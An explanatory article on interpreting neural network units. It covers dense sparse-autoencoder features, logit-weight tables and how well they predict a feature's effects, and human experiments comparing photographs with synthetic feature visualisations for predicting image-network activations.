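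But a dense feature is not necessarily meaningless. The curve-detecting unit examined in *Curve Detectors*, a study of an image network, fires in 11% of cases, so it would count as dense under the same threshold. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are a by-product of SAE training. They removed the space spanned by the dense features of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. Very few dense features formed. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features formed again, so the dense features come from the model's activations.

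Most dense features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature cannot take a negative value, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each feature's histogram shows only the values on one side of zero, so a reader has to combine the two histograms to see the whole distribution.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six classes, several of which would be hard to recognise from activating examples. One class raises or lowers the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Feature 15287, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another class seems to help control how certain the model's prediction is. Features in a third class change meaning from passage to passage. One opposite pair appeared to separate facts about casinos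 from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team strengthened one feature or the other while the model wrote a continuation, then had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge could not decide in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages, as they do on a dashboard.

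Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Interpreting dense features one at a time may also be a mistake, because *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn dense features that span the same space but differ individually. Penalising dense features during training can split them into rarer ones, but a commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that this could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to what the model represents.

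### Missing firings

The histogram doesn't show where the feature fired. It can look the same whether ten thousand firings are spread over ten thousand documents or all occur in one long file.

More seriously, the histogram omits every input on which the feature should have fired but did not. Suppose the invented feature's concept is present on 20,000 tokens and the feature fires on half of them. The histogram would look the same if the concept were present only on the 10,000 tokens where the feature fires. Adding a bar for zero activations would not help, because it would combine the 10,000 misses with almost ten million tokens on which the feature is correctly inactive.

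*Curve Detectors* gets slightly further by plotting a unit's values before the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The plot shows how close the unit came to firing on the inputs where it stayed off, but not which of those inputs contained a curve. To find misses, a researcher needs another way to know where the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could use their DNA proxy to look at random tokens where the proxy detected a sequence but the feature was off. In the one case they describe, the text was DNA, and the feature began firing on the next token.

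## What can a reader learn from the table of logit weights?

The table of logit weights shows how an active feature affects the output, whereas the activating examples and the histogram show when the feature activates. A feature can promote something different from what activates it, because its activation depends on the encoder weights and its effect on the output depends on the decoder direction.

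### From a direction to a list of tokens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream $r$ by its unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token the logit $r \cdot u_t$.

A feature with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$ adds $f d$ to the residual stream. Since the multiplication is linear, this adds

$$f \,(d \cdot u_t)$$

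to the logit of token $t$. The number $d \cdot u_t$ is the token's logit weight. Computing it for the whole vocabulary takes a single matrix multiplication. Researchers call this way of reading a direction the logit lens.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens, and a feature has the direction (1, 0.5). The last column assumes that without the feature, the three tokens would have equal logits, and so a probability of 33% each.

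| Token | Vector | Logit weight | Direct effect at activation 3 | Probability at activation 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | +6 | 95% |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 | +3 | 5% |
| C | (−1, −2) | −2 | −6 | Less than 0.001% |

The feature raises B's logit, but B's probability falls from 33% to 5% because A's logit rises more. Only the differences between logits affect probabilities, so a token on the "raised" list can still become less likely.

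The feature's effect on probabilities also grows much faster than its activation. The feature multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^f$, which is about 2.7 at activation 1, 20 at activation 3 and 400 at activation 6. Weak activations may therefore have little influence on the next token even when they make up much of the feature's total activation.

### What the calculation leaves out

The derivation assumes that the feature's contribution reaches the end of the model unchanged. This is nearly true in the final layers. In earlier layers, the rest of the model can amplify the contribution, cancel it or use it to compute something else. For this reason, Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, warn against reading too much into the table. They also note that some features may help to predict tokens further ahead, which a table of next-token effects would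 not show.

The derivation also skips a normalisation step. Before the unembedding, models rescale the residual stream by an amount that depends on everything in it, including the other active features. If the scale at some token halves every number, the effects in the example become +3, +1.5 and −3. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the sizes in the table are not the logit changes that would occur in a real text. Some researchers instead apply the normalisation to the feature's direction alone, which is still an approximation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared rankings with and without the normalisation for a similar calculation about attention, and found average correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. They did not run this check on the output tokens.

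### The shape of the whole distribution

A dashboard typically lists ten tokens from each end of the ranking, out of about 50,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary. Bloom and Lin examined the full distribution of logit weights for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Most distributions were roughly normal with a few outliers, and the positive outliers were often related words. For example, feature 6649 raises the logits of tokens related to statistics. The tokens it lowers most have no evident theme, which is common.

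Three statistics identify logit weight distributions with unusual shapes. The standard deviation measures how spread out the weights are. The other two use $z$, the number of standard deviations a weight is above the mean (negative if below). Skewness is the average of $z^3$, which is positive if the longer tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average of $z^4$, which is large if a few weights lie very far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

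Each invented case below consists of 50,000 normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1, some of which have then been shifted. The last column gives Bloom and Lin's class of feature that each case resembles.

| Shift | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten tokens raised by 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 | Local context |
| 2,000 tokens raised by 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 | Prediction |
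| A third of the vocabulary raised by 6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Partition |
| A fifth of the vocabulary lowered by 3 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 3.1 | Suppression |

Local context features promote a few specific tokens, such as those that close a bracket or a quotation. Prediction features promote a larger class, such as digits, tokens in capitals or verbs in one form. Partition features split the vocabulary in two, usually by whether the next token starts with a space or a capital letter. Suppression features lower the logits of a set of tokens, and Bloom and Lin are unsure how to separate them from partition features. They give no exact thresholds for any of the classes and did not count how many features fall into each.

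The ten tokens on a page may not reveal a pattern that is visible in the full distribution of logit weights. Feature 4467's dashboard gives no obvious clue to what the feature does. When Bloom and Lin coloured its weights by whether each token begins with a space, the two groups separated clearly, showing that the feature promotes tokens without a leading space. The top tokens for feature 89 suggest that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution shows that it promotes many kinds of all-capitals tokens.

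They searched for such patterns systematically with a test that biologists use to check whether a set of genes is unusually active. A program ranks the vocabulary by logit weight and goes down the list, adding to a running total for each token in a chosen set and subtracting for each token outside it. A high peak in the total means that the set is concentrated near the top of the list. The highest-scoring feature in their tests promotes verbs ending in "-ing". Its apparent exceptions were "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the software had wrongly labelled as verbs.

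The test can only find token sets that someone has thought to include, and a high score can mislead. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but the tokens it raises include titles such as "Mr", and the ten it lowers most mainly relate to women. The feature often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin concluded from the examples and from trying out prompts that it seems to be about gender more generally.

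### Reading weights and writing weights

Liu and Deng applied the same idea to both the input and output sides of features in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the output side, they multiplied the normalised decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as a dashboard does. For the input side, they estimated which tokens activate a feature by multiplying its encoder weights by the embedding matrix, which holds the vector the model uses to represent each input token.

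They then asked how many features have a coherent list. A feature had to pass three tests:

- Its top ten tokens are spelled alike, as "http" and "https" are.
- Its top ten tokens have similar embeddings.
- Its effect is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens, as measured by entropy.

Liu and Deng used the medians at one layer as cutoffs for every other layer. For the output side, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, 24.0% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests on the output side. One feature that passed raises the logits of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

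These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. About 50% of Gemma's features passed when Liu and Deng loosened all three cutoffs from the median to the 25th percentile, and about 10% passed when they tightened them to the 75th. The tests also favour features that promote variants of a single word, so the R-promoting feature that Sun and colleagues found would probably fail, although its effect is easy to describe.

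As a check, Liu and Deng used a Llama model to judge whether each feature's top five tokens shared a meaning. They sampled 1,000 features that passed all the tests and 1,000 that failed all of them, at each of eight layers for each model and each side. The Llama model's judgements agreed with the tests at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The comparison left out features that passed only one or two tests, which are the hardest to judge.

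The pattern across layers is more robust than the percentages. In both Gemma models, the share of features that pass is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, the two sides separate:

| Llama-3.1-8B | First layers | Last layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input side | Very high | Negligible |
| Output side | Near zero | Over 50% at the final layer |

The difference probably arises because Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses a separate matrix for each. In Gemma, a direction that matches "dog" as an input therefore also matches "dog" as an output. A feature's encoder and decoder weights are also closely aligned in Gemma, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the larger model.

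A coherent table on the dashboard of an early Gemma feature may therefore list the tokens that the feature recognises rather than those it helps to predict. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and Bloom and Lin give this as a reason for caution about their own results. The tokens can help to distinguish the two cases. The "golden" feature described earlier raises the logits of several tokens that can follow that word, so at least part of its table looks like prediction.

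### Does the table predict what the model does?

Liu and Deng also tested whether features with coherent tables affect the tokens at the top of those tables. They sampled up to 100 such features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took its strongest example from Neuronpedia, cut the text off at the token where the feature peaks, set the feature's activation to zero, and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. As a control, they repeated this with another feature that was active at the same position, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, and had failed all three coherence tests.

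Removing the feature with the coherent table had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. It changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison feature. In Gemma, the median change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. The table is most informative near the end of the model, as the derivation suggests, but it has some predictive value even more than thirty layers before the end.

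The comparison favored the coherent feature, because the measured token was always that feature's top token, which the other feature had no particular reason to affect. Liu and Deng also measured the change in probabilities across the whole vocabulary, and it was also far larger for the coherent features. But they matched the pairs on the length of the decoder direction, not on activation. The coherent feature was at its peak while the other was merely active, which could account for part of the gap in both measurements. The experiment still supports the claim that the table identifies tokens the feature affects, at least where it fires most strongly.

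Most features failed the coherence tests, but a feature with a meaningless table could still influence attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. In each attention head, how strongly a token draws on an earlier token depends on how well its query matches the earlier token's key. Liu and Deng multiplied the features' decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next layer. By their criteria, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% of those in Llama strongly direct the query of at least one head towards a few keys. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature changed that head's attention more than removing a comparison feature did.

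These shares also depend on the cutoffs, and the calculation has every feature in the dictionary compete for attention at once, though few are active together in practice. Still, the experiment shows that a feature can matter in a way that a table of output tokens doesn't show. In Gemma, features with incoherent tables tend to be more involved in attention than those with coherent ones.

### Combining the table with the examples

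Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much each kind of evidence contributes. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of features from three sources:

- **Activating examples**, mostly the strongest ones.
- **The logit weight table**, with the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens.
- **Measured token changes.** The team set the feature to a high activation while the model processed 32 random passages, and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. Unlike the table, this includes the effects of later layers.

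They scored each description twice. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same for two random features. A language model then had to pick out the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream:

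| Description written from | Input test | Output test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activating examples | 57% | 49% |
| Logit weight table | 50% | 57% |
| Measured token changes | 45% | 55% |
| All three | 67% | 65% |

Activating examples did better on the input test, output evidence did better on the output test, and all three sources together did better on both. Adding output evidence even improved predictions of what activates the feature, by ten points over examples alone. A 50% pass rate on the input test is better than it sounds, because a description also fails if the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences.

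The table's advantage does not hold everywhere. For SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, descriptions from the examples passed the output test 72% of the time and those from the table 64%. For SAEs trained on the outputs of Gemma's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, descriptions from the table passed the output test only 37% of the time, barely above chance, and the input test 21% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the table scores worse on the output test in early layers, and they describe that test as fairly noisy.

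### When the examples and the table disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on the table with descriptions based on activating examples, by hand, for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the description from the table was a broader version of the concept in the examples, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

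The table of logit weights and the activating examples can suggest different descriptions of a feature, and both can be right. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of feature 5635 at layer 19. It is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". A reader would call it a feature for events from the examples alone, or for units of time from the table alone. Together they suggest a feature that prepares the model to write phrases such as "election year". Another feature fires on text about business competition and promotes "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

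If the examples are coherent but the table is not, the page supports a claim about what activates the feature but not about its effect. The feature may act through later layers or attention, or the model may not use it. Coherent examples with an incoherent table are expected in an early layer of Llama, since features there mostly recognise input tokens.

If the table is coherent but the examples seem unrelated, the page supports a claim about the feature's direct effect. The examples may still share something, such as the kind of token that comes next, which a reader can look for in the text after the highlighted words. The feature that promotes tokens without a leading space probably fits this pattern, because such a token can come next in very different passages.

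If a model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, agreement between a feature's activating examples and its table of logit weights is weaker evidence than it appears. A feature that only detects "dog" may then have "dog" in both its examples and its table, even though "dog" rarely follows itself in text.

The distinction matters for steering, in which researchers amplify a feature to change what a model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an effect on the model's output that people can understand. People usually choose features for steering by looking at the tokens that activate them, and Arad and colleagues argue that this can give poor results. The table is a better guide for this purpose than the examples, though amplifying the feature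 and reading the output is more direct than either.

The table can also help when a page has no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that appeared dead on Neuronpedia and built prompts from the tokens in each feature's table and from its measured token changes. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can fire, but it is too unlike ordinary text to show much about when the feature fires in practice.

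## Do natural examples help people predict a unit better than synthetic images?

Researchers can explain a unit in an image network with photographs or synthetic images, and many expected synthetic images to explain it more precisely. A group centred on the University of Tübingen tested this in two experiments by showing people one kind of image or the other and measuring how well they predicted the unit's activation on new images. People predicted clearly better with photographs in the first experiment and about equally well with either kind in the second.

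### Making a synthetic image

To make a synthetic image for a unit, a program starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as each pixel changes. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats. For a channel, the program usually raises the average activation over all positions in the image.

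On its own, this procedure produces poor images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares the result to an optical illusion for neural networks, an image full of noise and fine patterns that do not appear in photographs but make the network respond strongly. These patterns seem to arise partly because some layers skip positions as they scan the image, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

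The remedy is regularisation, which steers the search towards more natural images. In its simplest form, the program looks for the image $x$ that gives the highest value of

$$A(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $A(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nobody knows how to write down a perfect $R$, so researchers use substitutes. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third approach uses a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

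A single synthetic image may also show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore generate several at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. One unit's single image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Some images in the varied set had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that it detected fur. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

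### Why synthetic images were expected to show causes

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. Suppose a unit's activation is $3s + 0r$, where $s$ is the amount of striping in an image and $r$ is the amount of roundness. If the most striped photographs are of baseballs, the unit's top examples will all be baseballs, and a reader can't tell whether the stripes or the round shape matter. The gradient with respect to $(s, r)$ is $(3, 0)$, so gradient ascent adds stripes without changing roundness and produces a picture of stripes without a ball.

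Olah and colleagues give real cases of this kind, such as a unit whose photographs suggest baseballs but whose synthetic image suggests stripes. Another unit could be detecting animal faces or snouts, and a third could be detecting clouds or fluffiness.

They also recognise that a collection of photographs supplies varied examples without a special term in the objective and covers the whole range of activations, whereas optimisation generally produces examples at one extreme. They place all the methods on a scale of regularisation, with photographs at one end and unregularised images at the other, where misleading correlations are least likely but the connection to real use is weakest.

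The argument is about what information the images contain, not whether people can extract it. Until 2020, researchers mostly relied on their own impressions to judge that.

### The two-photograph test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this question with a forced-choice task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is an image network made up of channels. They used the same method and settings as Olah and colleagues, on the network where Olah and colleagues had developed that method, Inception V1.

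In a standard trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a channel, and the other shows nine that activate it least. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One strongly activates the channel, and the other is among the images that activate it least. The participant tries to pick the one that strongly activates the channel, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then sees the right answer. There is no time limit, and guessing is right half the time.

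Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could to get an upper bound on how much the images can help. They ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by the channel's average activation, and took the reference and query images from the top and bottom of the ranking. A programming error slightly changed the selection, so the strongly activating query came from the photographs ranked 91st to 110th, which are still within the top 0.22%.

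In Experiment I, ten people familiar with image networks answered questions about 45 channels from nine layers. Each participant did the task with synthetic reference images, with photographs and with no references. Accuracy was 82 ± 4% with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (± two standard errors). Without references, accuracy was close to 50%, so participants could not reliably answer from the queries alone.

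Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average. The advantage held in most layers, from those that detect simple textures to those that detect parts of objects.

The advantage of natural images did not hold for every channel. For one channel, nine of the ten participants were right with photographs and four with synthetic images. For another, the numbers were reversed. These results are noisy, with ten answers per channel. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the hardest displays tended to have very varied references, or references whose common element was not a familiar concept. Some channels seemed to depend on a tiny detail such as an eye. The researchers also reported that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

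### Experts, chosen units and the number of images

Experiment II tested 10 experts and 13 lay people on 80 channels. The researchers told the lay people that the strong references were the "favorite images" of a computer program. Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. A small difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed with 23 participants, but people evidently don't need to be familiar with neural networks to do this task.

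The researchers also checked whether units chosen for publication give too favourable an impression. Nine of the 45 channels in Experiment I were hand-picked, mostly from those that Olah and colleagues had identified as interpretable. Accuracy was slightly higher on these than on the other channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the results for synthetic images and photographs (p = 0.035). On the hand-picked channels too, accuracy was higher with photographs than with synthetic images.

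The number of images shown mattered more. Experiment II varied whether participants saw one or nine images of each kind, and whether they saw the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four combinations. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest displays, the matching result from Experiment I, and a later online repeat.

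| Experiment | Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| II (23 people) | One strong | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| II (23 people) | Nine strong, nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| I (10 people) | Nine strong, nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Online repeat (260 people) | As in Experiment I | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Moving from the smallest display to the largest added 18 points for photographs and 8 for synthetic images. Any of the many details in one photograph might be the one that matters, and more photographs can rule some out. Synthetic images from the same unit may share more of their details, even with the term that rewards variety, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

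The weak reference images also help participants. Several said that they looked for the query that resembled these images and chose the other one. Since the researchers measured activations before the network sets negative values to zero, the weak images are those that produce the most negative activations, and they can share a clear theme. A participant can therefore succeed by recognising what suppresses a channel without understanding what activates it.

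The online repeat is the strongest evidence of the four rows because it had far more participants, 130 for each kind of reference image. The same group recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, but tested only one of the network's four types of channel. The 19-point gap is close to the gap for the largest display in Experiment II. Accuracy with synthetic images ranges from 65% to 82% across the three experiments with full displays, so the 82% usually quoted from this work is the highest of these results.

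Participants' impressions of the synthetic images were also mixed. Before the main task, they rated how intuitively the synthetic images for three hand-picked channels explained photographs that activate the same channel, from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the same channels again at the end, and the ratings rose significantly for only one.

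### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose between two photographs without knowing what causes an activation. If the nine references all show dogs, for example, they can pick the query with a dog whether the channel detects fur, snouts or grass. After reviewers and audiences asked about causes following the first experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a second, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when that cause is hidden.

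The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. The patch was 90 pixels on a side, about 40% of the picture's width, and had the average colour of the pixels it covered. A program tried every possible position, then placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. Both copies show the same scene, so matching the general subject to the reference images does not help.

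Each participant saw one of five displays, with 50 online participants per display. Everyone judged 18 channels, two from each of nine layers, with one channel of each type per layer.

| Display | What participants saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Nine synthetic images | 68 ± 4% |
| Natural | Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
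| Blurred | Nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most | 66–67% |
| None | No references | 60 ± 3% |

Participants were significantly less accurate with no references than with any of the four reference displays, which did not differ significantly from one another. Given the margins of error, accuracy with synthetic images could be about five points higher or lower than with photographs, but the large advantage that the argument about causes would suggest is unlikely.

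The reference images added little to what participants could work out from the query images alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right about 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied part of the picture. Neither rule uses any information about the channel, yet the best display was only four or five percentage points better.

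The online participants' low accuracy does not seem to come from a lack of effort. The two first authors did all the trials themselves and were only one to six points more accurate. Participants also took longer when they had references, and agreed with one another more than expected by chance.

A grey-brown square might also make a photograph so unusual that the network processes it differently. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels for each photograph before and after adding the square. The two lists overlapped in 97.8% of cases, so the square probably had little effect on the network as a whole.

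Accuracy varied far more between channels than between types of display. Participants did well with a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, whichever references they saw, and did worse than guessing on another. They also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Many trials were hard because both patches had similar effects, and the patch's fixed size and shape made it impossible to cover some causes precisely.

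Blurring the surroundings in photographs did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the argument that synthetic images help by leaving out irrelevant surroundings. Accuracy may be limited more by the task or the channels themselves than by how well the display isolates a cause.

### Better synthetic images

Both experiments used the 2017 method, which researchers had tuned on Inception V1. Synthetic images might help more if a better method produced them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) propose one, called MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

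They start from a failure of the older method on large modern networks, where the synthetic images contain far more fine detail than photographs do. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The older method adjusts both. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ordinary photographs and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

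$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the list of fixed magnitudes and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves back together into an image. The optimiser cannot fill the image with fine noise because it cannot strengthen the fine waves. People also recognise objects mainly by phase, so fixing the magnitudes should make objects only slightly harder to recognise. MACO can also produce a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that the optimisation barely changed.

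In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online to test the method with a version of the covering task. They excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Participants saw four reference images made with the older method, MACO, or MACO and the mask, and a control group saw none. Everyone judged units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network.

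MACO images helped. The table shows the change in the odds of a correct answer relative to the control group, calculated from the estimates that Fel and colleagues report. The last column converts that change into accuracy for a person who would score 60% without references, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Reference images | Odds of a correct answer, relative to none | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
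| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method | × 1.3 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | × 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | × 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the older method, and the difference between them was not significant. The ViT was harder to predict than the other two networks.

The MACO study had no group that saw photographs, so it shows that MACO improves on earlier synthetic images but not that it matches natural ones. It is also an easier test of understanding than the earlier covering experiment, because all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class such as peacock. A participant who recognises a peacock in the references knows what to look for, and the word "peacock" would probably have worked as well. The channels in the Tübingen experiments come from inside the network and have no names.

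The placement of the patches also differed. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues put the second patch where it left the activation highest, as in the earlier experiment. The patch often landed on the background, and participants without references were right 83% of the time. The researchers then put the second patch on another object or another part of the same object.

More natural pictures may also represent a unit less accurately. When the researchers removed the two random changes that MACO makes to the image during optimisation, the image activated its unit more than twice as strongly but looked less like photographs of the class. They acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an accurate picture of that pattern may have to look unnatural.

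### Does the test favour photographs?

In Borowski and colleagues' task, the queries are photographs, and so are the references in the condition where participants did best. These references and the query that strongly activates the unit come from the same small group of 110 images, so they may share backgrounds, colours or subjects that have nothing to do with the unit. This could give photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of explaining a unit is to understand its behaviour on natural inputs. They add that, according to supporters of synthetic images, freedom from the limits of photographs should let such images capture more precisely what a unit detects.

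The reply is convincing for anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour on ordinary images, but it does not settle why photographs help. In the covering task, both queries show the same scene, which removes most of the benefit of shared subjects, and photographs lose their advantage. Some of their advantage in the first task therefore probably comes from resemblance rather than from insight into causes. But the covering task was harder for everyone, which would shrink any difference, and synthetic images still did not clearly outperform photographs.

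Synthetic images also differ from the queries in that they activate a channel about ten times as strongly as the strongest photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation early, when the activation matched that of the photographs, but the images had weak colours and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, suggest a related explanation for the results. For units in the last layer of Inception V1, they found that synthetic images take very different paths from photographs through most of the network. A synthetic image may then activate a unit for reasons that do not apply to any photograph. Their evidence concerns only the last layer, whereas the prediction experiments used channels throughout the network.

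Because the queries are extreme, a score of 92% measures how well people can tell the photographs that activate a channel most from those that activate it least. Nearly all photographs fall somewhere in between, so the accuracy figures are upper bounds, as Borowski and colleagues intended. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images seems more robust. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found photographs more helpful in every network for which they compared the two, although accuracy fell sharply with less extreme queries.

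Channels may also be the wrong thing to explain, because some are polysemantic, like the Inception V1 unit that responds to both cats and cars. For such a unit, nine photographs can show each kind of thing separately, and one may well resemble the query, while a synthetic image may blend them into something unfamiliar. This could account for some of the advantage of photographs, and a cleaner set of directions might reduce it. The hand-picked channels are a partial check, because researchers chose them for being easy to interpret, and photographs still did better on them. But there were only nine of them, and none of the experiments tested directions that combine several channels, such as those an SAE finds.

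## Do the strongest examples teach people how a unit behaves at ordinary strengths?

In the experiments so far, the strongest examples mostly don't teach people how a unit behaves at ordinary strengths. People who study a unit's strongest photographs can usually recognise other photographs that activate it extremely strongly, but they do much worse with photographs that activate it somewhat less. Zimmermann and colleagues found this in 2023, when they ran the two-photograph test on nine image networks and then made it harder on two of them. There is a related pattern in language models, where a feature's label tends to fit its strong activations better than its weak ones.

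### Nine networks, one test

The 2023 study began with a different question, whether larger and more modern networks are easier to interpret. There were reasons to expect this. A network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several kinds of thing, and networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's. The team chose networks that vary in four ways:

| What varies | Networks |
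| --- | --- |
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Design | Deeper or wider networks (ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201) and newer building blocks (ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each in one version trained on about 1 million images and one pre-trained on 400 million |
| Robustness | ResNet-50, and a version trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image |

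GoogLeNet is another name for Inception V1, the network in the earlier Tübingen experiments.

Online workers did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five very easy ones as attention checks. For each network and each kind of reference image, the team kept recruiting until 63 people had passed its checks, so about 30 people judged each unit. It rejected people who missed more than one of the easy trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position more than 90% of the time. Of 133,310 answers about 767 units, 76,000 passed. About a fifth of the rejected answers came from people rejected only for taking part more than once.

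With photographs as references, participants were about 80% accurate for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants did worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than with the oldest, GoogLeNet. Neither a network's classification accuracy nor the similarity of its decisions to human ones predicted how well participants did with photographs. The team planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest it considered relevant in practice, so the study could have missed a gain of two or three points from scale.

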